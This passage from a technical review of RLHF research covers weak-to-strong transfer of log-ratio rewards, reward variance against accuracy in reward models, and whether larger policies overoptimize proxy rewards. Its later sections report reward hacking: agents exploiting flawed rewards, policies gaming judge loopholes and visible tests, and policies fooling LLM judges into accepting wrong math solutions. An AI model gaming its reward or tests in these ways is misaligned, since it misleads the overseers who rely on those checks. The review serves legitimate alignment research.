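2. At each position, the small model's versions from before and after reinforcement learning both give probabilities for the student's 16 most likely next tokens.
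3. The reward for each token is the log of the ratio between those two probabilities.
4. The update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely, with more weight on tokens the student already favors.

If reinforcement learning tripled the small model's probability of writing "check" at some point, that token earns a reward of 1.1. A token earns nothing extra for leading to better steps later.

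These are the results on AIME, an American high-school competition with 30 problems a year, averaged over 32 attempts per problem:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B teacher, before and after reinforcement learning | 28.5% → 51.3% | 24.0% → 37.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% → 58.3% | 36.8% → 43.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% → 63.1% | 40.5% → 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% → 77.6% | 65.6% → 68.8% |

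The last two students were already better than the trained teacher, so a weaker model did improve stronger ones. These two students gained less than the teacher did.

The approach also saved computation. Running 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on the 1.5B model and 320 hours on the 7B model, each on 32 A100 GPUs. The transfer to the 7B model added about 4 hours on eight GPUs. After the same number of steps, the 7B model usually did better with transfer than with direct reinforcement learning, though longer direct training might have closed the gap. In a second comparison, from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B, transfer only matched direct reinforcement learning.

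Scoring the student's own answers removes the problem with $Z'$, because the best policy under the ideal objective depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Training also covers the student's own mistakes, which a fixed dataset may not contain.

The drawback is that the student can move into text that neither version of the small model would write. If a token's probability rises from 0.001% in one version to 0.01% in the other, the reward is 2.3, the same as for a rise from 5% to 50%, even though the smaller rise may be little more than noise. Feng and colleagues found that higher rewards did not reliably go with better accuracy. After 40 training steps, one student had moved further toward the teacher with solutions of up to 6,000 tokens than with solutions of 2,000 tokens, but its average AIME score was lower (45.6% against 48.8%). They suspect that the small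 models' log-ratios become unreliable late in long solutions.

The best value of $\alpha$ also varied between pairs of models. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust it during training, raising it when the average reward is positive and lowering it when negative, within a default range of 0.5 to 2.5. Even 0.5 allows far less extrapolation than WSPO's 0.1.

Separate evidence suggests that implicit rewards lose accuracy on unfamiliar answers. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the log-ratios of an 8B model aligned in English to rank the model's own answers in several languages. GPT-4o agreed with 71% of the rankings in English but only 54–57% in Spanish, Russian, German and French. Pairing the non-English answers with an English version of the prompt raised agreement to 61–69%. Each figure is based on 100 pairs,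 so the differences between languages are rough.

### Which changes transfer, and to which models

Larger students do not always gain more from the signal. *Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested direct on-policy distillation with a 4B teacher whose score on seven math contests had risen from 24.8% to 56.1% through reinforcement learning. Students with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters started at 26–28% and finished at 54.0%, 57.6% and 56.0%, all within about 2 points of the teacher. On programming problems, the two largest students finished about a point above a 4B teacher trained separately on code.

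Hou and colleagues improved on this by saving a third copy of the teacher halfway through its training. If the two halves of training changed the relative probabilities of the likely next tokens in opposite directions, their method ignores the overall change at that position in the text. Such a reversal may mean that the teacher's final preference there was partly an accident of training. The method raised the math scores by 1.6 to 2.2 points.

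Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, varied the source of the log-ratio. They kept the strength at $\gamma=1$ and trained the same student, Qwen3-8B, which began with 18.4% accuracy on eight math contests:

| The two models compared | Accuracy gap between them | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, before and after reinforcement learning | 16.2 | 9.8 |
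| Qwen3-4B, before and after reinforcement learning | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, before and after supervised fine-tuning | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, between a middle and a late stage of reinforcement learning | 5.4 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, neither with extra training | 8.9 | 3.4 |

The effects of training for a task transferred well, but those of a difference in size transferred poorly. The first three rows show no amplification at equal strength. In the fourth, the student improved from 18.4% to 43.5%, almost five times the teacher's gain from 44.7% to 50.1%, but it also had much more left to learn. Late training seems to have pushed in much the same direction as early training, so a small improvement in an advanced teacher could produce a large one in a less advanced student. The same mechanism could explain some of the amplification in the chat experiments, where a small model's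 limited ability kept its score low.

A useful change can fail to transfer to another family of models. The log-ratios of Qwen3-4B lowered the accuracy of the older Qwen2.5-7B by 1.7 points. Transfer in the opposite direction worked, with models built on Qwen2.5 raising the accuracy of Qwen3-8B by 25 to 32 points. Wu and colleagues partly repaired the failure by replacing the "before" model with Qwen2.5-3B, after which Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.7 points. This repair brings the method closer to ordinary imitation, because if the "before" model were identical to the student, the two would cancel in the formula at $\gamma=1$ and the target would be the teacher. The student still reached only 8.5% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 44.7%.

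## Does a more accurate reward model make a better teacher?

A more accurate reward model is often a better teacher, but not always. Accuracy depends only on how the reward model orders answers. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, and mainly on the scores of answers the policy writes. A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still train the policy slowly, while a less accurate one trains it faster, at least at first.

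### Four answers and two reward models

Reinforcement learning usually trains a language model by policy gradient. The policy writes answers, and each update makes those that score above its average more likely and those below it less likely. In the simplest case the policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. An update with step size $\eta$ changes the logit of answer $y$ by

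$$\eta\,\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the policy's answers.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the moon question equally often. A is correct and clear, B is correct but vague, C mixes truth and error, and D is the atmosphere story. Here is one update of size 1 with each of two reward models:

| | A | B | C | D | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance of scores |
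|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Scores, accurate model | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 6 of 6 | 0.0005 |
| Scores, spread-out model | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 4 of 6 | 0.875 |
| Policy after the accurate model's update | 25.2% | 25.1% | 24.9% | 24.8% | – | – |
| Policy after the spread-out model's update | 35.3% | 18.9% | 24.3% | 21.4% | – | – |

The first training step raises the policy's average quality from 1.5 to 1.506 with the accurate reward model and to 1.68 with the spread-out one. The second gain is 29 times as large, even though the spread-out model ranks the second-best answer last. A KL penalty would not change this step, because its gradient is zero until the policy has moved.

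The spread of a reward model's scores determines how fast the policy learns, but not whether it gets better or worse. If the spread-out model's scores for A and D were swapped, the variance would be the same, but average quality would fall to 1.26.

With a KL penalty, flat scores also limit how far the policy can move from the reference model, however long it trains. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under the accurate model's scores writes A only 33% of the time.

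Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 50 would solve the problem here. Rescaling is harder in practice because a reward model scores many prompts on one scale, and it may separate the answers to some prompts much better than the answers to others. Training also estimates each update from a few sampled answers, so larger scores amplify the sampling noise.

None of this matters for best-of-$n$, which picks the highest-scoring of several answers and so uses only their ranking. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, and they are right about best-of-$n$.

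### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of this result. They define reward variance as the average squared difference between an answer's score and the policy's average score for that prompt. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, whether proxy or true, is at least proportional to

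$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. When the variance is low, the objective is almost flat around the starting policy, and its higher derivatives are small too, so the slope cannot steepen quickly.

They also proved that, for policies with a separate logit for each answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. For training to be fast, the inaccurate model has to score one good answer far above everything else, and the policy has to produce that answer often enough for training to find it.

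These theorems show that low variance is bad, but they don't show that high variance is enough. *MMR1* (2025) gives a partial converse for a basic policy-gradient method by showing that a prompt's reward variance sets a minimum on the expected improvement. But this improvement is measured by the training reward, which may be wrong.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with a strong public reward model as the gold reward. They relabeled comparisons with the gold reward and trained five reward models on them, varying the share of prompts whose answers came from the policy itself. For a sixth, they took the gold reward and shrank its scores a thousandfold on half the prompts, which left every ranking correct. They put all the rewards on a common scale before training. These are five of the seven rewards they compared:

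| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each kind | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

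After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in gold reward was 0.83, compared with −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. But these correlations come from only six reward models, including the one whose variance the researchers had deliberately reduced. In repeats with 1-billion-parameter policies, the correlation for variance was between 0.26 and 0.41. An average of variance and accuracy usually predicted the gain better than either did alone.

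The choice of algorithm may also matter. Training with the flattened reward was slow under RLOO, which does not rescale scores to equalize their spread on each prompt. Another common algorithm, GRPO, divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, which would remove the accurate model's disadvantage in the four-answer example. Razin and colleagues used GRPO, but not with the flattened reward.

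Accuracy can also mislead simply because benchmarks usually measure it on answers from models other than the policy. In the table, training on more UltraFeedback answers raised accuracy on those answers from 63% to 76% but lowered it on the policy's own answers from 66% to 59%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly reports that reward models built on a different base model from the policy, or trained on different prompts, did well on its benchmark and in best-of-$n$ but lagged in reinforcement learning.

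### The best teacher depends on the policy

A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's answers but nearly identical scores to another's. Razin and colleagues trained six policies with each of four public reward models and measured the gain in gold reward. "Tuned" policies are pretrained models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves, and "Instruct" policies are the developer's own chat versions.

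| Starting policy | GRM-Gemma, 2B | GRM-Llama, 3B | RM-Tulu, 8B | RM-Gemma, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, tuned | **0.176** | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | 0.280 | 0.278 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.105 | **0.124** | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia 2.8B, tuned | 0.140 | **0.167** | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 0.248 | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.243 |
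| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.096 | **0.099** | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best teacher changed with each 1-billion-parameter policy. GRM-Llama was the best for every policy of around 3 billion parameters, though its lead in the last row is within the noise, so it is less clear that the best teacher depends on the policy at that size. RM-Tulu, the largest reward model and the most accurate on UltraFeedback answers, was the best teacher for only one policy. RM-Gemma had the highest variance for all six policies and always produced the largest rise in its own score. It was also the least accurate on the policies' answers and never produced the largest rise in gold reward.

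An error's effect also depends on the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) showed that a wrong score does little damage if the policy almost never writes the answer, or if the score is too low to draw the policy toward that answer. Some errors help. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer worth 0.6 on 60% of attempts, an excellent one worth 1 on 1%, and worthless ones otherwise. With correct scores, the first update raises the mediocre answer's logit 22 times as much as the excellent one's, and training can stall around the mediocre answer for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer's logit rises.

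Shang and colleagues built accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted RLHF results better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. The researchers saved reward models at many points during training, with accuracies of 64–77% for factuality, 49–69% for relevance and 44–70% for completeness. They used each one to train T5 models, an older family of small language models, to answer ambiguous factual questions. Reward models in the middle of the accuracy range produced the best policies for all three qualities and all three policy sizes.

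This is weaker evidence than the later experiments provide. Other reward models graded the policies, and these graders were 70–78% accurate, about the same as the best reward models used in training. A more accurate teacher could therefore have led to better answers without the graders recognizing them as better. All the results come from one dataset and one reward-model architecture. Reward variance explains the results only in part. For relevance and completeness, the best teachers gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones did, but for factuality they gave less variable rewards.

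### What size adds

A small reward model with good training data can be more accurate than a much larger one. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* averages 75.2 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. The developers trained the series on 26 million comparisons selected from 40 million. People carefully checked a small set, using search engines and other tools, and these checked examples guided the language models that labeled more pairs. The developers also repeatedly looked for pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong.

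In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter one. The checking procedure mattered as well as the people. Human annotation raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure with its tools.

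Larger models still score higher when the data are the same. The Qwen3 models in the series average 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 at 1.7 billion, 77.8 at 4 billion and 79.3 at 8 billion.

The small reward models also work well for training policies. A Llama 3.1 8B policy averaged 33.2 across four chat benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised that to 34.4 with the developers' older 27-billion-parameter reward model and to 38.2 with the new 4-billion-parameter one. The gap was smaller for a Qwen2.5 7B policy, which averaged 49.0 with the older reward model and 50.2 with the new one.

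Experiments on code show more clearly that a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher. In *CodeScaler* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 81.5 on a reward-model benchmark, and a specialized 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 78.8. The Skywork model was also better at picking the best of eight programs. Yet policies trained with the smaller model averaged 35.4 on coding tests, while those trained with the Skywork model averaged 29.3. *R-Align* (2026) compares two judges with similar benchmark accuracy, one with 14 billion parameters and the other with 32 billion. An 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving when trained with the smaller judge but collapsed when trained with the larger one.

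Those comparisons mix size with differences in training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, separated the two better. They trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the same labels and used them to teach a 4-billion-parameter policy to write stories. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the labels and graded the results on the Elo scale used in chess. When the judges gave only a verdict, the policy's best rating was 1488 with the 4-billion-parameter judge, 1549 with the 8-billion and 1719 with the 14-billion. A policy rated 1719 would be expected to win about 79% of comparisons against one rated 1488, so making the judge larger than the policy still helped considerably.

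*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise reports the best chat results, after controlling for style, with its largest reward model, which had 72 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter one mostly taught the policy to write longer answers. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) found that a 32-billion-parameter reward model beat a 9-billion-parameter one on reasoning but did worse on a general chat benchmark.

In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a judge's accuracy was a worse guide than its size to how good a policy it would train. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size, yet verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Reward variance can't explain this directly, because the policy learned only which of two stories had won. The reasoning judges' accuracy on human-written stories may not have carried over to the policy's stories.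 Or the gold judge, itself a verdict-only Qwen3 model, may have favored stories from policies trained by similar judges. A different judge preferred the verdict-only side's stories in just 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to settle the matter. In one setting, 94% of the verdict-only side's stories had the same opening line.

Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of how weak a supervisor is in weak-to-strong training. This fits the finding that labels from a trained 125-million-parameter judge were about as useful as GPT-4's. But the small Skywork models are accurate because their labels came from careful people and stronger language models, and a person overseeing a system beyond human ability would have no such source of better labels.

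### How long a fast start lasts

A less accurate reward model can be the better teacher over a short run, but a more accurate one may do better over a longer run. Razin and colleagues' main runs lasted six epochs. When they trained for longer, the gold reward leveled off sooner with a learned reward model than with the gold reward itself, and could fall. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence, meaning they had changed less.

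Best-of-$n$ performance does not reliably predict which reward models will work well in reinforcement learning. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed about equally well in best-of-$n$, but two of them quickly made the policy worse during training.

The benefit of training the judge can disappear as the policy continues to train. Raychev and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge before and after preference training. The policy taught by the trained judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the policy taught by the untrained judge.

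## Do more capable policies overoptimize a weaker reward model more?

Experiments so far have not consistently found that more capable policies overoptimize more. In most tests that trained language models of different sizes against the same reward model or judge, the larger models exploited its errors no more than the smaller ones did. In one test, the largest policy started to get worse much sooner than the smaller ones. But the tests that measured exploitation used policies with at most 8 billion parameters, and agents in simpler simulated environments have found some exploits only once they became capable enough.

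### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI made the first extensive measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed more judgments than people could cheaply supply, so they replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was always labeled as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ or by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score of its answers.

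One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. When a 12-million-parameter proxy chose among 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Among 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too.

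The researchers measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. For best-of-$n$, this has an exact formula. Let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's answers that score below the chosen one. For a single random answer, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of $n$, the density of $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

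Choosing the best of 1,000 answers therefore gives a KL of about 5.9. When a policy changes only slightly, KL grows with the square of the change, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, as a measure of distance. These two curves fitted the change in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ measures the benefit of optimization and $\beta$ measures how strongly overoptimization counteracts it. This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty. Each of the two methods has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which also depend on the proxy.

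Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-$n$, $\alpha-2\beta d=0$, so

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning, $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0$, so

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R^*=\beta d^*.$$

For best-of-$n$ with illustrative values of $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$, gold reward peaks at $d=2$, a KL of 4, with a gain of 0.8. Reaching that peak takes about 150 answers per prompt. With 22,000 answers, $d$ is 3 and the gain falls to 0.6. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$, the gain peaks at 0.74 when $d=7.4$, a KL of 55, and falls to zero at a KL of about 400.

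Those KL values differ because reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random errors in the proxy do not necessarily make gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then raises expected quality by

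$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality}+\text{variance of noise}}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in score is a gain in quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Quality falls only if something else is present, such as occasional very large errors. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

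Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so optimization could go further before the gold reward began to fall. In the reinforcement learning example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.08 moves the peak from a KL of 55 to 245 and raises the gain from 0.74 to 1.25. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes should also help. If a developer splits the same distance into $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold reward. At the peak for $\beta = 0.10$, four rounds would add about 1.0. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and did not test it.

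### A policy five times larger

To test the effect of policy size, Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less before its peak. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger one to overoptimize faster. The proxy reward also exceeded the gold reward by nearly the same amount for both. Using a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

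After the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the larger policy also had a lower KL divergence from its starting point than the smaller policy. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may be a better model of the human demonstrations it learned from, without optimizing harder against the reward model.

*Does RLHF Scale?* also found that larger policies gain less. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on math, coding and science benchmarks fell from 4.4 to 1.9 points as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. These benchmarks have known answers, so the result doesn't depend on a gold model. But a smaller gain is not evidence of more overoptimization, because a better policy may have less left to learn.

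According to a footnote in the 2022 paper, one result "contradicts some other internal findings" at OpenAI, but that result concerns reward models' training data, not policy size. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and the larger ones did not need much less data to pass this threshold.

The policy-size result is limited evidence. Two sizes cannot show whether an effect would appear gradually or suddenly in larger models. Both policies came from the GPT-3 family and had the same kind of fine-tuning. The gold model was no larger than the larger policy, so both it and the proxy could have overrated the same exploit. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

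### Agents that found new exploits

Capability had a clearer effect in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained neural networks to act in four simulations: highway traffic, COVID policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed reward functions and varied the networks' parameter counts by factors of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine, optimizing the flawed reward lowered the true reward. In four of those five, the networks' behavior changed abruptly at a certain size and the true reward dropped sharply.

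In one traffic simulation, the true goal was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then didn't have to brake for it, so average speed rose, but the stopped car never completed its commute.

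Training time and precision of control mattered as well as parameter count. In Riverraid, longer training at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then raised the proxy reward while lowering the true one. Finer control over a car's acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. Most of the proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, even when measured on the behavior of fully trained agents, so a positive correlation did not rule out harmful exploits.

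Greater capability did not always hurt performance on the true goal. When the Riverraid agents earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, which was the true goal. Some of the harmful cases depend on a debatable choice of true goal. The larger COVID agent kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early. It counted as worse because Pan and colleagues included in the true goal the political cost of imposing restrictions before the public saw a need for them.

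### Why equal KL is not equal capability

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists the findings of Pan and colleagues as a risk that grows with scale and the policy-size result of Gao and colleagues as roughly flat. Canale argues that such findings measure different things. The two results are compatible because a policy's KL measures how far it has moved from its own starting point, and a more capable policy has a different starting point.

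Suppose a reward model gives its highest score to a certain kind of convincing but false proof. A small policy writes such a proof once in a billion attempts, and a larger one once in a thousand. If a policy starts with probability $p$ of writing one, training it to always do so requires a KL divergence from its starting point of at least $-\log p$, which is 20.7 for the small policy and 6.9 for the larger one. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers would select such a proof 63% of the time with the larger policy and about one time in a million with the small one. At equal KL, the larger policy would overoptimize far more.

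Policy size makes little difference when the exploit is easy for both policies, such as padding an answer with extra sentences. The nearly equal gaps that Gao and colleagues found suggest that their policies mostly used easy exploits. In the traffic simulation, by contrast, only the larger networks learned the harmful strategy.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) shows that whether a policy learns to exploit a loophole depends on what it already tries. The researchers built a judge that accepted every math answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. In one run, the policy began exploiting this loophole at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. Another policy, which the researchers had not primed to use loopholes, wrote only 5 exploiting answers in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the judge.

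Capability can also make exploits less attractive by improving the honest alternative. If an exploit scores 0.8, a policy whose honest answers score 0.4 gains a lot by switching to it, but one whose honest answers score 0.9 loses. *SpecBench* (2026) fits this pattern. Its coding agents could see one set of tests while they worked, and researchers then ran a hidden set. Almost all the agents passed most of the visible tests, but the stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though even the strongest had some gap. However, *SpecBench* compared finished models, so it does not show what would happen if each were trained against the same visible tests.

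Reasoning and tools complicate any comparison by parameter count. A policy that can draft an answer, run code and revise may find an exploit that it would almost never produce in one attempt. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a base model, on the same tool-use tasks. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained to reason with reinforcement learning, exploited flaws in the tasks much more often. Size can't explain the difference, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it comes from a better ability to find exploits and how much from a stronger tendency to use them.

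### When the policy is its own reward model

DPO trains a policy without a separate reward model, yet the policy can still get worse with more optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They varied the strength of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 compare each policy's summaries with the ones in the dataset.

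With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Under light constraints, policies often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fit these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fit them about equally well.

Here the smallest policy overoptimized the most. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference model under the same constraints and began to get worse almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none when trained with IPO, one of the methods tested. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers, while DPO always rewards a larger margin.

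The smallest model also relied more on superficial cues. Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length predicted its implicit reward much more strongly in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. Penalizing length during training did not prevent overoptimization, which suggests that the policies were exploiting other features too.

This result is weak evidence about how a large policy behaves when trained against a fixed reward model. Under DPO, a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model, and larger reward models were harder to overoptimize in the 2022 experiments. A better reward model could therefore explain the whole advantage of the 6.9-billion-parameter policy.

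### Newer tests with a fixed judge

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues published a test with a wider range of policies. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write stories, using comparisons from 4-billion-parameter judges. With a judge that gave only a verdict, larger policies did better, with best gold ratings of 1013 for the 0.6-billion-parameter policy, 1488 for the 4-billion and 1736 for the 8-billion. The 4- and 8-billion policies reached these ratings late in training, at steps 420 and 450 of about 460.

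The results differed with a judge that reasoned before its verdict. The largest policy still had the highest peak, but it peaked around step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smaller ones peaked near the end of training. The reasoning judge was also worse for training larger policies. Compared with the verdict-only judge, it raised the smallest policy's peak rating by 35 points, which is within the noise, but lowered the largest policy's by 302 points.

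This is the most direct evidence so far that a more capable policy can overoptimize sooner. In the separate run where a 4-billion-parameter policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501, its rating by the reasoning judge rose from 1808 to 1972. The verdict-only judge was harder to exploit. In a shorter experiment, reducing the KL penalty fiftyfold raised the policy's best gold rating from 357 to 1122.

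The effect of policy size remains uncertain because each setting had only one training run. The comparison also matches policies by training step rather than by KL, so the largest policy may have declined earlier because it changed more per step. The KL records from these runs are too unreliable to check this. The gold judge's possible bias toward policies trained by verdict-only judges also adds uncertainty here.

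In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested a narrower range of policies on problems with known answers. Wang trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math, rewarding solutions that a language model judged correct without seeing the reference answer. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that was correct until its last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

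These are averages over two to four runs. The acceptance figures use a cutoff at which the judge initially accepted 80% of that policy's correct solutions. The fourth column gives the number of steps until the judge accepted 30% of the wrong solutions it would have rejected at the start.

| Judge | Policy | Wrong solutions accepted, before and after training | Steps to 30% | Policy's accuracy, before and after |
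|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 45% → 99% | 14 | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1.5B | 56% → 98% | 17 | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 27% → 86% | 17 | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.5B | 36% → 78% | 23 | 61% → 59% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.5B | 45% → 91% | 19 | 33% → 11% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1.5B | 54% → 91% | 34 | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 16% → 47% | 49 | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 22% → 54% | 45 | 61% → 61% |

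Before training, every judge accepted more of the larger policy's mistakes than of the smaller one's. This fits the worry that a more capable model makes more convincing errors. But training did not widen the difference. With the three weaker judges, the larger policy took longer to exploit them and lost less accuracy. With the strongest judge, the two policies were about equal.

The choice of judge mattered much more than the choice of policy. Wang tested a claim by Kenton and colleagues (2026) that this kind of exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. In one comparison, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger advantage over its 0.5-billion-parameter policy than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over its 1.5-billion-parameter policy, but the policy fooled the smaller judge about 2.6 times sooner and more thoroughly. Across all 12 pairings, better judges resisted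 exploitation more, but there were too few pairings to statistically separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap between judge and policy.

*Nemotron-Cascade* also suggests that overoptimization depends on the reward model, since the same policy's answers grew longer with the smallest reward model but kept a stable length with the largest.

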